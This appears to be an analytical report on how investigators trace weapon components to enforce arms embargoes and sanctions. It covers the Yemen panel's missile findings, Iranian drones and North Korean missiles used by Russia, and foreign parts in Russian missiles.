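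The panel and the Secretary-General differed partly because they were applying different rules. To find a breach of the Yemen embargo, the panel had to show that the missiles arrived after 14 April 2015. The Secretary-General was reporting on resolution 2231, whose restrictions on Iranian transfers took effect on 16 January 2016. A shipment in October 2015 would have breached the embargo but predated those restrictions. The panel argued that the Houthis would have used the missiles when the bombing began in March 2015 if they had already had them, but this couldn't show whether the missiles arrived before or after January 2016.

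The panel also went further beyond the physical evidence than the Secretariat did. None of the guidance components that the Secretariat dated appeared to be newer than July 2010, so the earliest possible assembly date was almost five years before the embargo. The panel used its knowledge of Yemeni politics and the Houthis' behaviour to narrow that gap, while the Secretariat left the date open. The Secretariat also left the date open for weapons seized in Bahrain and an explosive boat that the UAE had recovered. It was confident that some of the parts were Iranian but found no sign of when they had left Iran.

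An earlier shipment might still have been unlawful. The United Nations noted that an earlier resolution on Iran's nuclear programme would have covered any such missile transfer from Iran between December 2006 and January 2016. The dispute about dates is therefore mainly about which rule Iran broke, if it sent the missiles.

The panel's finding had little immediate effect in the Council. In February 2018 Russia vetoed a British draft resolution that expressed concern about it, and the Council renewed the sanctions without mentioning Iran. Still, after inspecting debris from ten missiles, the panel wrote in a confidential report that summer that it "continues to believe" Iran had transferred missiles after the embargo began.

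### Fewer replies and a missing arms expert

By 2025 the panel was in a much worse position to repeat this work. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen had sent 87 letters for that year's report, and 55 of them (63 per cent) were still unanswered on 15 August. The panel's tables for 2017 show 57 unanswered letters out of about 190, or 30 per cent. Its January 2018 report gave a figure of 25 per cent, which covered only requests to states. In January 2020 the panel put the share for 2019 at about 40 per cent.

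The increase is real but probably somewhat exaggerated, because the experts' contracts began only on 1 April 2025 and nobody had more than four and a half months to answer. Companies' replies matter most for tracing, and companies reply less often than the overall rate suggests. Even in 2017, six of the panel's ten letters to companies were still unanswered when it reported.

The panel also had no arms expert while it was writing the 2025 report, so the report contains no detailed analysis of weapons. The UN appointed the other four members on 17 March 2025, and their contracts began three and a half months after the previous mandate had expired. It appointed the arms expert, Alberic Botella, on 9 September, six days after the panel had sent its report to the sanctions committee. He took up his post on 3 October, the day the committee considered the report.

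In June 2025 anti-Houthi forces seized 750 tonnes of weapons and equipment bound for the group. Panel members inspected seized material in July and treated the June seizure as proof that the embargo was still being violated. But they didn't examine the material part by part, the way their predecessors had examined the Borkan-2H. The panel's mandate was due to end on 15 December 2025, but the Council renewed it in November for another year.

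Conflict Armament Research (CAR) did much of the detailed work instead. CAR's *Powering the Houthis*, published in May 2026, covers more than 800 missile and drone components seized in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, the parts seized in June 2025 belonged to at least a dozen weapon systems, including ten types of missile. Some of the parts were for Iranian-origin missiles that CAR had not previously seen in Houthi hands.

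The label codes that match parts to missiles help show that these were organised sets for building weapons, even where the parts were ordinary commercial goods. The date of the seizure also avoids the problem the Secretariat could not solve in 2018, because material captured at sea in June 2025 was clearly in transit long after the embargo began. However, The National reports that forces at war with the Houthis captured the material, so the record of how they captured and stored it matters as much as it did for the Saudi debris. CAR can publish this evidence, but it has no authority to find a state in non-compliance.

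Iran still rejects the accusations. In January 2025 its UN ambassador, Amir Saeed Iravani, said a later panel report lacked credible evidence and relied on unreliable sources, according to Iran International's *Iran says it is not supporting or training Yemen's Houthis*.

Research from XCEPT, a programme that studies conflict across borders, has found that the Houthis now make many of their weapons inside Yemen from smuggled and imported components. The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* describes parts arriving from several sources, sometimes with traders who don't know what they are carrying. In 2018 the panel could argue that the Houthis were unable to build the Borkan-2H missile, so it must have come from abroad. For a drone built in Yemen from commercial parts, an investigator would have to trace the parts through sales records, which the panel largely managed without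 for the missile.

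## Iranian and North Korean weapons fired by Russia

Russia used its veto to shield Iran in the Yemen case. From 2022, Ukraine and Western governments accused Russia itself of breaching UN resolutions. They said it was firing Iranian drones and, from the end of 2023, North Korean missiles, and that the resolutions forbade it to acquire either.

The UN Charter allows a permanent member to vote in such a case. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully, but not when it votes on sanctions. The veto doesn't apply to procedural questions, such as whom to invite to a meeting, and it can only block a resolution, not make the Council adopt one.

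### Resolution 2231 and the range of a drone

Resolution 2231 of July 2015 endorsed the nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries, including Russia. Its general ban on Iranian arms exports lapsed in October 2020, almost two years before Iranian drones appeared in Ukraine. The case against Iran and Russia therefore depended on a narrower rule, paragraph 4 of annex B, which required the Security Council to approve certain transfers to or from Iran in advance.

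According to the United Nations' June 2023 report on the resolution, the rule covered everything on an agreed list, which included drones with a range of at least 300 km and related parts and technology. It also covered any other goods "that the State determines could contribute to the development of nuclear weapon delivery systems".

The Shahed-136 has a reported maximum range of 2,000 km, which Hayes notes is far above the threshold. The exact figure hardly matters, because a drone with a quarter of that range would still need approval. But the figure is for the Shahed-136 only. Ukraine also reported finding Shahed-131s and Mohajer-6s, and an investigator would have to establish the range of each.

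Iran argued that paragraph 4 restricted only goods that the exporting state considered useful for delivering nuclear weapons, and that it had never supplied any. This reading is weak because it would let any state exempt its own exports by declaring them harmless, and the list with its 300 km threshold would serve no purpose.

Iran was also inconsistent about the facts. On 8 December 2022, Reuters' *West presses U.N. chief to inspect drones used by Russia in Ukraine* (2022) reported that Iran denied supplying the drones. Less than two weeks later, Malay Mail (2022) reported that Iran had acknowledged sending drones to Russia but said it sent them before the February invasion. The earlier date would not have made the transfer lawful, because paragraph 4 had been in force since January 2016.

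The voltage converter made in January 2023 also contradicts Iran's account. If the drone containing it came from Iran, as CAR concluded, the drone left Iran no earlier than that month, almost a year after the invasion began. By July 2023 CAR had found drones of the same design that it believed Russia had built itself. But even if Russia had assembled the earlier drone from an Iranian kit, paragraph 4 would have covered the kit.

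In October 2022 Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, insisted that the drones were Russian-made, according to Al Jazeera's *Russia, Iran defiant amid UN pressure over Ukraine drones* (2022). The electronics could not settle where the drones were made. Hayes reports that investigators identified the brands of more than 1,400 components from 20 drones of this type, and only 15 were Russian or Iranian. The engines were more useful, because in April 2023 Conflict Armament Research identified their maker as Mado, an Iranian company. Three months later it traced two other types of component to another Iranian firm, Sarmad Electronic Sepahan.

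### What the UN Secretariat examined

No panel of experts monitored compliance with Resolution 2231. The Council had closed an earlier panel on Iran when the nuclear deal took effect, and it relied instead on reports from the Secretary-General, whose staff examined weapons when states invited them.

Ukraine said in October 2022 that it had shot down more than 220 Iranian drones in little more than a month and invited UN Secretary-General António Guterres to inspect the wreckage. Polyanskiy told Guterres and his staff to "abstain from engaging in any illegitimate investigation" and said Russia would otherwise have to reassess its collaboration with them.

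The Council discussed the dispute that month. The UN's chief lawyer briefed it on Article 100 of the Charter, which forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments. France replied that "it is Russia that is engaging in blackmail", according to the United Nations' *9167th Meeting (PM)*. Russia kept arguing that Guterres had no mandate to send anyone. In December he said only that the UN was examining the "available information", and the American deputy ambassador, Robert Wood, accused the Secretariat of "apparently yielding to Russian threats".

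Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine asked UN staff to examine the debris in Kyiv "or any other suitable location". The Secretariat did not need to go to Kyiv to see a drone, because by May 2023 Britain had two that Ukraine had recovered and lent to it. Ukraine had compared its finds with drones from the Middle East. One part it used for comparison was a "Model V9" gyroscope, which the Secretariat itself had found in the drones used to attack Saudi Arabia in 2019.

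The UN Secretary-General's *Application de la résolution 2231 (2015) du Conseil de sécurité* (December 2023) reports that UN staff examined the remains of a Houthi cruise missile in Yemen and concluded that it was Iranian. They also travelled to Britain to inspect ballistic missile parts that the Royal Navy had seized in the Gulf of Oman, and found that these resembled parts from earlier Houthi missiles.

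The report makes no finding on the drones in Ukraine. It records that UN staff attended a briefing in October 2023 at which American and British officials displayed debris from Ukraine beside debris from attacks in northern Iraq. The comparison was useful because Iran's Revolutionary Guards had publicly claimed those attacks. But the report doesn't state whether the parts matched, and it records no examination of the two drones in Britain.

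Russia dismissed the American evidence as speculation, and Iran called it entirely fabricated and without legal value. Both had also objected to the evidence from the Gulf of Oman, but UN staff examined it anyway, so their objections alone don't explain why the UN treated the two cases differently. Russia's threat to reassess its cooperation probably had some effect, although the Secretary-General gave no reason. The lack of a UN finding is not evidence about where the drones came from. CAR's evidence that they were Iranian is strong, but CAR had no authority to make a finding for the UN.

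### The expiry in 2023 and the sanctions restored in 2025

Paragraph 4 expired on 18 October 2023. This made any later case much harder, because an investigator would have to prove that a drone left Iran before that date. A component's date code can't prove this, because it shows only the earliest date the weapon could have been made.

The Secretary-General's staff met this problem almost immediately, when Israel complained about missiles and drones that the Houthis had launched at it in October and November 2023. The weapons looked similar to earlier ones the staff had judged Iranian, but the staff couldn't independently determine whether they were Iranian or whether they had left Iran before 18 October.

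Resolution 2231 also included a "snapback" mechanism for restoring older UN sanctions. If a party to the nuclear deal notified the Council that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Russia therefore could not use its veto to stop the sanctions returning. It would have needed nine votes for such a resolution and no veto from any other permanent member.

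Hayes reports that Britain, France and Germany proposed extending the resolution and its snapback mechanism in July 2025. They reached no agreement with Iran and triggered the mechanism on 28 August. The Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and then a Russian and Chinese proposal for a delay. The three European countries and the United States consider the sanctions to have been back in force since 27 September 2025, New York time. Russia, China and Iran say that the Europeans had no right to trigger the mechanism and that the restoration of sanctions is void.

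If the restoration is valid, the law is now simpler than it was in 2022, because Resolution 1747 of 2007 forbids Iran to export any arms, whatever their range, and requires states to prohibit their nationals from buying them. A component made after September 2025 could again help prove a breach if the weapon or the relevant part came from Iran. But the restored ban is not retroactive, which leaves a gap of just over 23 months from October 2023.

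It may also have come too late to matter much for complete drones. Hayes cites an estimate that Russia built at least 4,700 drones of this type at its Alabuga factory between January and August 2024. An investigator can therefore no longer assume that a wrecked Shahed-type drone came from Iran, and may have to prove the origin of its engine or another part instead.

### The ban on North Korean weapons

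The rules on North Korea have no expiry date and are less open to dispute. Resolution 1718 of 2006 forbade North Korea to export several types of heavy weapon, including missiles with a range of at least 25 km, and forbade other states to buy them. Resolutions 1874 of 2009 and 2270 of 2016 widened the ban to all arms and related materiel. Russia voted for all three.

The missile that hit Kharkiv belongs to a series that North Korea first tested in 2019, when it was already banned from exporting missiles. Any export would have been unlawful, so investigators had to show only that the missile was North Korean and had left the country. In the Yemen case, the UN panel also had to establish that Iranian missile parts had arrived after the embargo began, which it had to infer from Houthi behaviour.

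The Council created the UN panel on North Korea in 2009, after the country's second nuclear test, and renewed it every year until 2024. Ukraine sent the panel information about the Kharkiv missile in January 2024. In its final report, dated 7 March, the panel said it was investigating reports of North Korean arms supplies. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal on 28 March. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained.

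France and the EU said Russia had used its veto to close the panel and prevent an investigation of its own conduct. The timing supports them, but Russia had also objected to the sanctions themselves. It said that they harmed ordinary North Koreans and had failed to produce a political settlement, and that the Council had repeatedly refused to review them. The Council could have reviewed the sanctions without closing the panel, so these objections explain Russia's opposition to the sanctions better than they explain its veto.

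Despite the veto, the panel's mandate ran until 30 April, which gave three of its experts time to inspect the debris in Kyiv from 17 to 19 April. They sent their report to the sanctions committee on 25 April. The committee did not publish it, but journalists obtained a copy. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-UN experts say North Korea missile landed in Ukraine's Kharkiv* (2024), the 32-page report concluded that the debris "derives from a DPRK [North Korean] Hwasong-11 series missile" and that this violated the embargo.

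The experts were more careful about Russia. Sue and colleagues explain that the missile's presence in Ukraine was enough to show that North Korea had broken the ban, whoever fired it. A finding against Russia also required evidence that Russian forces had controlled the missile. The experts' only information about its trajectory came from Ukraine, and they wrote that a launch from Russia by Russian forces "would probably indicate procurement" by Russian nationals.

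### The Council meeting of 28 June 2024

Jonah Leff, CAR's executive director, presented the organisation's evidence to the UN Security Council two months after the panel closed. The verbatim record of the Council's *9676th meeting* (2024) shows that Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, began by objecting to the presence of Ukraine and the EU, but he couldn't veto their invitations and both spoke.

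Leff showed the Council photographs of the missile and described the features CAR had used to identify it as North Korean. He said CAR had since inspected three more missiles of the same kind, which had hit Kyiv and Zaporizhzhia, and that its evidence "irrefutably establishes" the Kharkiv missile's origin. Ukraine's ambassador said Ukrainian authorities had found and examined at least 21 North Korean missiles.

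Leff's evidence about the missile was very strong, but two of his other examples proved less. He said a company supplied a microprocessor to a UN member state in late 2017, and that it was "then retransferred" to North Korea. If this is the 2017 component in CAR's published trace, the sales records stop at wholesalers in China and don't show who sent it on to North Korea.

He also mentioned a North Korean artillery rocket, dated 1977, that Ukraine had captured at the front. Its date doesn't prove a breach, because North Korea could have exported it decades before the UN ban. Leff said reports suggested it had come in a recent consignment, but proving that would take shipping records or similar evidence.

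Nebenzia called talk of North Korean missiles in Ukraine "unfounded" and said Russia's cooperation with North Korea complied with its international obligations. He dismissed the UN experts' report as "compiled by amateurs" but did not address CAR's measurements. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *UN experts say debris from North Korean missile found in Ukraine* (2024) notes that the Russian state news agency TASS had already tried to discredit the report in April, citing a UN source.

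Some of Nebenzia's specific objections deserve an answer:

- **It was not a report of the panel.** He was right. Three members wrote it, and the full panel never adopted it, although several ambassadors spoke as if it had. Sue and colleagues explain that an agreed version would normally have appeared in the panel's next report, in August or September. Russia's veto had made that impossible.
- **The inspectors included no ballistics professional.** Sue and colleagues reply that the three experts prepared with the panel's missile specialist and continued to consult missile experts from Kyiv. This is a partial answer, since the panel's own specialist did not travel with them.
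- **Only the British, Japanese and South Korean experts went.** Their governments all opposed Russia's war, so a reader has good reason to look for other evidence. But nationality doesn't change the number of bolts on a rocket motor, and CAR had photographed the same wreckage three months earlier.
- **Nobody had confirmed that the fragments were authentic.** The best reply came much later. In September 2025 North Korea published pictures of the housing for the missile's guidance system. Sue and colleagues found that the bolts in those pictures lined up with the remains photographed in Kyiv 17 months before. A forger in 2024 could not have copied those pictures, although the match is only partial because the explosion had destroyed most of the housing.
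- **The experts relied on biased sources.** This objection has most force on the launch site, for which they depended on Ukraine. It has much less on the missile's origin, which they established by examining the wreckage themselves.

Speakers at the meeting said little about these points. South Korea's ambassador asked how much more proof anyone needed, while Wood accused Russia of threatening rhetoric. Nebenzia said he would not waste time on a reply. North Korea's ambassador called the meeting illegal and attacked American arms exports, but did not explain the wreckage or specifically deny the claims about it. China said nothing about CAR's evidence and called for dialogue. Algeria argued that the sanctions committee could discuss the matter in a more technical and less political way, although that committee had just lost its experts.

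### The missile marked 113

Seven weeks after the meeting, on 18 August 2024, another North Korean missile came down in Rozhivka, near Kyiv. Conflict Armament Research (CAR) examined its remains on 3 September and found the number 113 on two of the parts that steered it. CAR took this to mean 2024 in the Juche calendar.

The find suggests that the number 112 on the Kharkiv missile stood for the year 2023, not the February 11 plant. Sue and colleagues also recorded longer numbers on the missile, including "112 0801" on a steering part and "1120901" on the front of the motor. The UN panel had interpreted a similar number on another North Korean missile as a full date. Read the same way, these two numbers stand for 1 August and 1 September 2023.

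If that interpretation is right, North Korea finished the Kharkiv missile no earlier than 1 September 2023, and Russia fired it at most 123 days after it was finished. The components alone would put the earliest possible completion date about six months earlier.

If the number on the Rozhivka missile means 2024, North Korea made the marked parts on or after 1 January, so the missile can't have come in the same delivery as the one that hit Kharkiv on 2 January. In that case, North Korea must have sent at least two deliveries. The record of the June meeting has South Korea's ambassador giving the Kharkiv mark as 102, which would mean 2013, but CAR's photographs show 112.

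### The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team

In October 2024 eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the panel's work outside the UN. RUSI's *Russia is Now Actively Funding North Korea’s Nuclear Programme* describes it as an attempt to replace the expertise lost with the panel. The two bodies differ in several ways:

| | UN panel on North Korea | MSMT |
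|---|---|---|
| Created by | The Security Council | A joint statement by eleven governments |
| Members | Individual experts, including Russian and Chinese nationals | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States |
| Reported to | The sanctions committee and the Council | The public |
| Renewal | The Council had to renew it each year | No Council vote needed |
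| Published reports | 20 between 2010 and 2024 | Two by March 2026 |

Neither the panel nor the MSMT could punish anyone. But the panel worked for a Council that included Russia and had urged all states to cooperate with the panel. The MSMT can ask for information only as a group of governments, and Russia can easily portray all eleven as its opponents. However, Russia has no vote it could use to close the MSMT.

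The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team published its first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia*, on 29 May 2025. Its second, in October 2025, dealt with North Korean hackers and IT workers, so the first is the relevant one for recovered weapons.

It has a separate section on CAR's missile investigations, with photographs of the rocket motor and the numbered steering part. It describes the number 113 as "possibly referring" to 2024, which is slightly more cautious than CAR's wording. The report cites Reuters for the UN experts' inspection. France, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States had all been on the sanctions committee that received the original document, but they presumably could not publish it because it was confidential.

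The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) repeated the findings of CAR and the UN experts on the Kharkiv missile, so it does not count as a third separate examination. The EU and Germany also help fund CAR, and Germany is a member of the team. This overlap doesn't weaken the physical evidence, which others can compare with North Korea's own pictures, but the team's endorsement adds little to it.

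Much of the rest is harder to check because the report attributes it only to "an MSMT participating state". One such state said North Korea had sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024. By April 2025 CAR had documented ten, so physical inspection can confirm repeated deliveries but not their total size.

Estimates of ammunition deliveries differ widely by source. An unnamed state put deliveries by sea at up to 9 million rounds between January and mid-December 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research organisation using public information, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million over a longer period, from August 2023 to March 2025. The state's figure covers more types of ammunition, which may explain part of the difference, but the report doesn't reconcile the two or provide the calculations behind the higher one.

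In April 2025, after months of accusations from the team's members, Russia and North Korea acknowledged that North Korean troops had been sent to Russia. This makes the members' intelligence harder to dismiss as invention, but the acknowledgement did not cover the missiles, for which the wreckage remains the best evidence.

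## Foreign parts in Russian-made weapons

No UN embargo covers Russia, so an American chip in a Russian-made missile, unlike a North Korean missile, is usually not evidence of a UN embargo breach. The exception would be a part from a country under a UN export ban, such as military equipment from North Korea. Tracing other foreign parts in Russian weapons helps governments enforce national and EU sanctions.

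### Which rules a foreign part may have broken

GRIP's *Russia*, an entry in the Belgian institute's embargo database, lists the EU as the only organisation with an arms embargo on the country. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies the arms trade, dates the embargo from 31 July 2014. It forbids EU nationals to supply Russia with arms, or with goods that have both civil and military uses if they are for the Russian military. Contracts signed before 1 August 2014 are exempt. China, where many of the traders are based, opposes sanctions that the UN Security Council has not authorised. CAR's joint paper with Hayes quotes a February 2025 statement of this position by the Chinese mission to the EU.

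Many parts also needed no licence when their makers sold them. American rules class low-technology goods as EAR99, which companies can export without a licence unless the destination is under an embargo or the rules prohibit the buyer or the intended use. The EU has a "catch-all" rule that can require a licence for an unlisted part, but CAR considers it narrow because it depends on where the end user is, not on whether someone later changes the stated use.

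The date on a part helps an investigator decide which rules to check:

| Date on the part | What its supply to Russia may have breached |
|---|---|
| Before August 2014 | Possibly nothing, since Russia may have bought it before the EU embargo |
| August 2014 to February 2022 | The EU embargo, if an EU seller supplied it for military use without an older contract, or another country's export controls |
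| After February 2022 | The much wider bans that followed the invasion, if they covered the part when it was sent |

Only a date after the bans settles the timing, since a trader may ship an old chip years later.

Most early finds in Ukraine were of little help in judging the 2022 bans, because the parts were made before the invasion. Militarnyi's *Russia assembles weapons from foreign components of several manufacturers* reports an early count by Conflict Armament Research (CAR) of 650 different components from 144 manufacturers. Many of the components were made after 2014, some of them in 2021, which suggests that the older controls did not keep all such parts out of Russia. CAR did not find a Russian weapon containing a part made after the invasion until March 2023, more than a year into the war.

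### Missiles and drones in CAR's sample

CAR's sample consists of 3,211 components from Russian weapons that its teams documented between February 2022 and April 2025. Foreign companies made 52.5 per cent of the missile parts and 67.7 per cent of the drone parts. Among parts of known origin, 41 per cent of those from missiles were Russian, compared with 10 per cent of those from drones.

One likely reason is that Russia copied its main attack drone from an Iranian model that already depended on foreign commercial electronics. Russia also needs very large numbers of drones, so its factories have good reason to use parts that anyone can buy in bulk.

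Kohanets, in *Chinese Components Dominate Russian Drones Used Against Ukraine, Says Intelligence Report*, describes Ukrainian intelligence findings, based on wreckage recovered in May 2025, that Chinese manufacturers made 60 to 65 per cent of the parts in Russian drones. A Chinese company that sells its own product to Russia may not break any Western law, so a rising share of foreign parts in drones doesn't necessarily mean that Western controls are failing.

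Such a sale may still break Chinese law. Reporters from The Insider and the research group Nordsint posed as Russian military contractors and contacted Harxon, a Chinese maker of satellite antennas. An employee acknowledged that the company worked with Russia's Alabuga drone plant and accepted a large order through a front company. The investigation found that suppliers were labelling such antennas as agricultural equipment to get around China's export ban.

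### What one Kh-69 shows about sanctions

The Kh-69 cruise missile that Ukraine recovered on 28 August 2024 is the best published case of Russia replacing foreign parts with its own. Russian companies made 29 per cent of the missile's components dated 2021, 90 per cent of those dated 2023 and 94 per cent of those dated 2024.

A little over half of the 466 components in this analysis were foreign. CAR reports that Russian parts made in 2023 made up 45 per cent of the total, or about 210 components. If those were 90 per cent of all the parts made in 2023, the missile also had about 23 foreign parts made that year, well after the bans came in.

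The figure for 2024 is based on far fewer parts. Russian components made up almost half of the 466, and 210 of those were from 2023, which leaves at most about two dozen from all other years combined. With so few parts, 94 per cent can only mean about 15 to 17 Russian parts and one other. The other part may well be Belarusian, because CAR found Belarusian components from 2024 in the missile.

Slow deliveries could also produce this pattern without any switch to Russian parts. Suppose a factory always buys half its parts abroad, and foreign parts take 18 months to arrive through traders while Russian ones take three. A missile built in May 2024 would then contain no foreign parts made after November 2022, and all its newest parts would be Russian. Sanctions would have delayed the foreign supply without reducing it.

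To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would compare the same circuit board in missiles built in different years and count the positions where a Russian part had replaced a foreign one. The answer is likely to vary with the kind of part. In this Kh-69, Russian companies made 30 of the 39 MOSFETs, a common type of transistor, but only 20 of the 71 voltage converters, while American companies made 37.

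CAR had documented three Kh-69s by April 2025, but its paper gives this breakdown for only one. Evidence from the Kalibr cruise missile suggests that any switch may have been temporary. *Russia has modified Kalibr missiles used in attacks on Ukraine, Kyiv says* (Levytska, 2026) reports the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's view that Russia tried to move the Kalibr to Russian electronics in 2023 and 2024. An onboard computer made in 2025 again contained imported parts. The ministry's experts think the Russian electronics may have made the guidance less accurate.

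Russia built the Kh-69 between April and June 2024, so if its makers were running a similar trial, CAR examined a missile from the middle of it. The Kalibr doesn't prove that new foreign supplies had resumed either, because the ministry also believes that Russia has probably not used up the components it bought before the sanctions, and a factory could have gone back to using those.

An Iskander ballistic missile fired at Kyiv Oblast on 10 July 2026 is further evidence against a lasting switch. Euromaidan Press' *62 of the 140 foreign parts in this Russian missile were American* (2026) reports that the missile contained more than 140 foreign components, 36 Russian ones and 11 Belarusian ones. Russian parts therefore made up at most about 19 per cent of the total. The article attributes only 82 of the foreign parts to specific countries, so the origin of about 60 is unclear.

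At least 20 of the Iskander's parts were made in 2025. Euromaidan Press concludes that foreign components got into a fired missile within about a year, but this follows only if some of those 20 parts were foreign, which the article doesn't specify. The manufacturing dates also don't show that Russia built the missile in 2025, since Russia could have finished it in 2026.

Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, says some Western parts in recent Russian missiles may date from late 2025 or even 2026, according to Kyiv Post's *Russian Missiles Used in Deadly Kyiv Strike Contained Newly Made Western Components*. If the manufacturers confirm those dates, the parts can't have come from old stocks. The August 2026 Ukrainian report on the Geran-4 drone, which described American and European parts only months old, suggests the same.

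### The Common High Priority List

The United States, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom keep a joint list of the goods they most want to keep from Russian weapons factories. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024), published by the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, names 50 kinds of goods by the six-digit codes that traders use on customs forms:

| Tier | Main goods | Reason for the ranking |
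|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits, including processors and memory chips | Critical to guided weapons; Russia lacks its own production and few companies make them |
| 2 | Radio, network and navigation equipment; some capacitors | Russia may make some but prefers Western ones |
| 3.A | Other electronics, such as transistors and power converters | Russian weapons use them, but more suppliers exist |
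| 3.B | Bearings, optics and aircraft parts | Russian weapons use them |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Factories need it to produce circuit boards and modules |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools | Russia's arms industry relies heavily on Western technology |

The list is a warning to exporters, and the licence requirements come from other rules. By September 2023, when the list had 45 entries, American law required a licence to send any of the listed goods to Russia or Belarus, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S., UK and EU Announce Updated List of Controlled High Priority Items* (2023). Many of the listed goods are EAR99, so a chip may need a licence for export to Russia but not to Hong Kong.

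CAR compared the list with the components it had documented in the Kh-69, the North Korean missiles and the Shahed-type drones. Fewer than 10 per cent of these components were not on the list. About 40 per cent of the Kh-69 components and more than 25 per cent of the drone components were in Tier 1. CAR calls the comparison indicative because some components could fall under more than one customs code.

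Governments chose these goods partly because they had already turned up in Russian weapons, so the list was likely to show high coverage when checked against more of those weapons. The codes are also very broad. One Tier 1 code covers integrated circuits that have no more specific entry, whether they are for a missile or a washing machine. Exporters can use the list to decide which products to check, but not to pick out a suspicious order from hundreds of ordinary ones.

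Hayes thinks the list's greatest weakness is that many simpler goods on it come from countries outside the group. Ignoring the list is not an offence, he notes, but British authorities ask exporters to prove they made proper checks, under threat of prosecution for breaching the Russia sanctions. An exporter may have a defence if it had no reasonable grounds for suspicion. A letter telling the exporter that its chips have been found in a missile would make that defence harder to use for the same customer's next order.

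### KB Navis and JSC Morion

If a larger unit carries a Russian company's name, investigators can also search trade records for that company's imports and work back towards the suppliers of the foreign parts, without waiting for a chipmaker to answer.

*Component commonalities in advanced Russian weapon systems* (2022), published by Conflict Armament Research (CAR) after a field visit that July, describes similarities between the electronics in different Russian weapons. CAR has found the SN-99, a satellite navigation unit made by KB Navis, in several Russian missiles, including the Kh-59 and Kh-101. A company like KB Navis is a good target for an embargo because a shortage there could delay several types of missile.

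Before the invasion, KB Navis bought navigation equipment through a European subsidiary. Those purchases stopped immediately after February 2022, while its trade with a company in China rose sharply. It had already bought much of its supply from China and Hong Kong, so it was expanding an existing supply route. The United States did not sanction KB Navis until February 2024, and the EU and the United Kingdom did not do so until November of that year.

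The company's products have since appeared in a new cruise missile, the Izdeliye-30, according to Ukrainian News' *Defense intelligence finds Western components in new Russian missile Izdeliye 30*. Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Foreign Components Used in Russia's New Izdeliye-30 Cruise Missile* reports that the missile's navigation system contained parts from manufacturers in China, the United States, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Only the dates on those parts could show whether KB Navis bought them after the sanctions.

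JSC Morion makes oscillators, which keep electronic circuits in time. CAR has found Morion's oscillators in the Iskander, Kinzhal and Kh-101 missiles, and before 2022 Morion had won 395 contracts to supply Russia's missile, rocket and aerospace industry. The United States sanctioned Morion in October 2024 and the EU did so in February 2025. Trade data showed it was still importing parts from Europe, North America and Asia through a company in China. In September 2025 this intermediary was under American sanctions but not EU ones.

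Neither case proves that a particular imported chip went into a missile, because trade records show what a company bought, not how it was used. But both cases are good evidence that the supply route changed, and wider figures support this. B4Ukraine, a coalition of campaign groups, found that indirect exports to Russia moved towards China and Hong Kong as other routes closed or came under closer scrutiny. American companies' goods became less common on this route, while German companies' goods increased the most among those from Europe.

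### Does tracing reduce the supply or only move it?

CAR argues that tracing can identify companies on which several supply chains depend, so that action against one company disrupts all the chains that rely on it. But in a joint paper with Hayes, it also concludes that sanctions have "primarily forced a shift" to countries without the same restrictions. Both can be true, because a weapons factory may switch to another trader after a trace identifies the one supplying it.

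Sanctions rerouted some of Russia's trade in restricted goods, but they also reduced the total. *Trade sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) uses Russian customs records to compare imports of restricted goods with imports of other goods before and after the invasion. Even after counting the goods that came by new routes, imports of restricted products were down 27 per cent through 2023. Output at companies that had relied on them fell by 14 per cent, and companies in the military supply chain had similar losses.

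The fall was larger for the 50 high-priority goods. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, put it at more than half by value, while Russia's arms factories needed more of these goods. China now supplies about 75 per cent of them. Hong Kong has taken over much of the trade in processors and some other chips, which may mean that Western-designed products still make up most of that trade. The tracker relies on what exporting countries report, so it would miss antennas declared as farm equipment.

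Price rises also suggest that some goods have become harder to get. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) found large price increases for sanctioned goods, even those from countries that had imposed no sanctions. *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (Ma, 2025) reports that the median price of such goods from China rose 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for those from other countries. Chinese sales of ball bearings to Russia rose 76 per cent in value but fell 13 per cent in quantity, so each bearing cost about twice as much.

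The evidence is weaker for chips. In 2025 Russia paid Chinese sellers about four times as much for high-priority goods as their other customers did, but the markup was smallest for Tiers 1 and 2, which include the chips that investigators most often try to trace. Across all suppliers, the markup Russia paid over the world price was below 50 per cent for most of the war and seems to have fallen recently. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that these results depend heavily on how one groups different goods and treats extreme prices.

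Higher prices can also attract new traders. *Working Around Sanctions* (2025), from the French economics institute CEPII, attributes the rise in Russia's import prices mainly to exporters taking larger profits. When a trader is sanctioned, those profits give others a reason to take over its business.

These studies measure the effect of sanctions as a whole, and tracing is only one source that governments use to decide on them. Its clearest contribution was documenting the parts found in weapons. Officials needed to know which parts were there, but not who had sold each one, to draw up the high-priority list. Sales traces matter more when a government wants to sanction a trader. According to WTTL, Spleeters has said that CAR passes information from manufacturers to the EU and the United States. CAR's joint paper does not identify a supply line that closed as a result.

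Sanctions on traders outside Russia can probably reduce its imports, not just reroute them. A modelling study, *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia*, found that targeted export bans on suppliers in third countries reduced Russia's imports of critical technology. But gaps between the sanctions lists weaken these measures, as the case of JSC Morion's Chinese supplier shows. KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026) reports further action against evasion this year but describes the overall sanctions system as largely unchanged.

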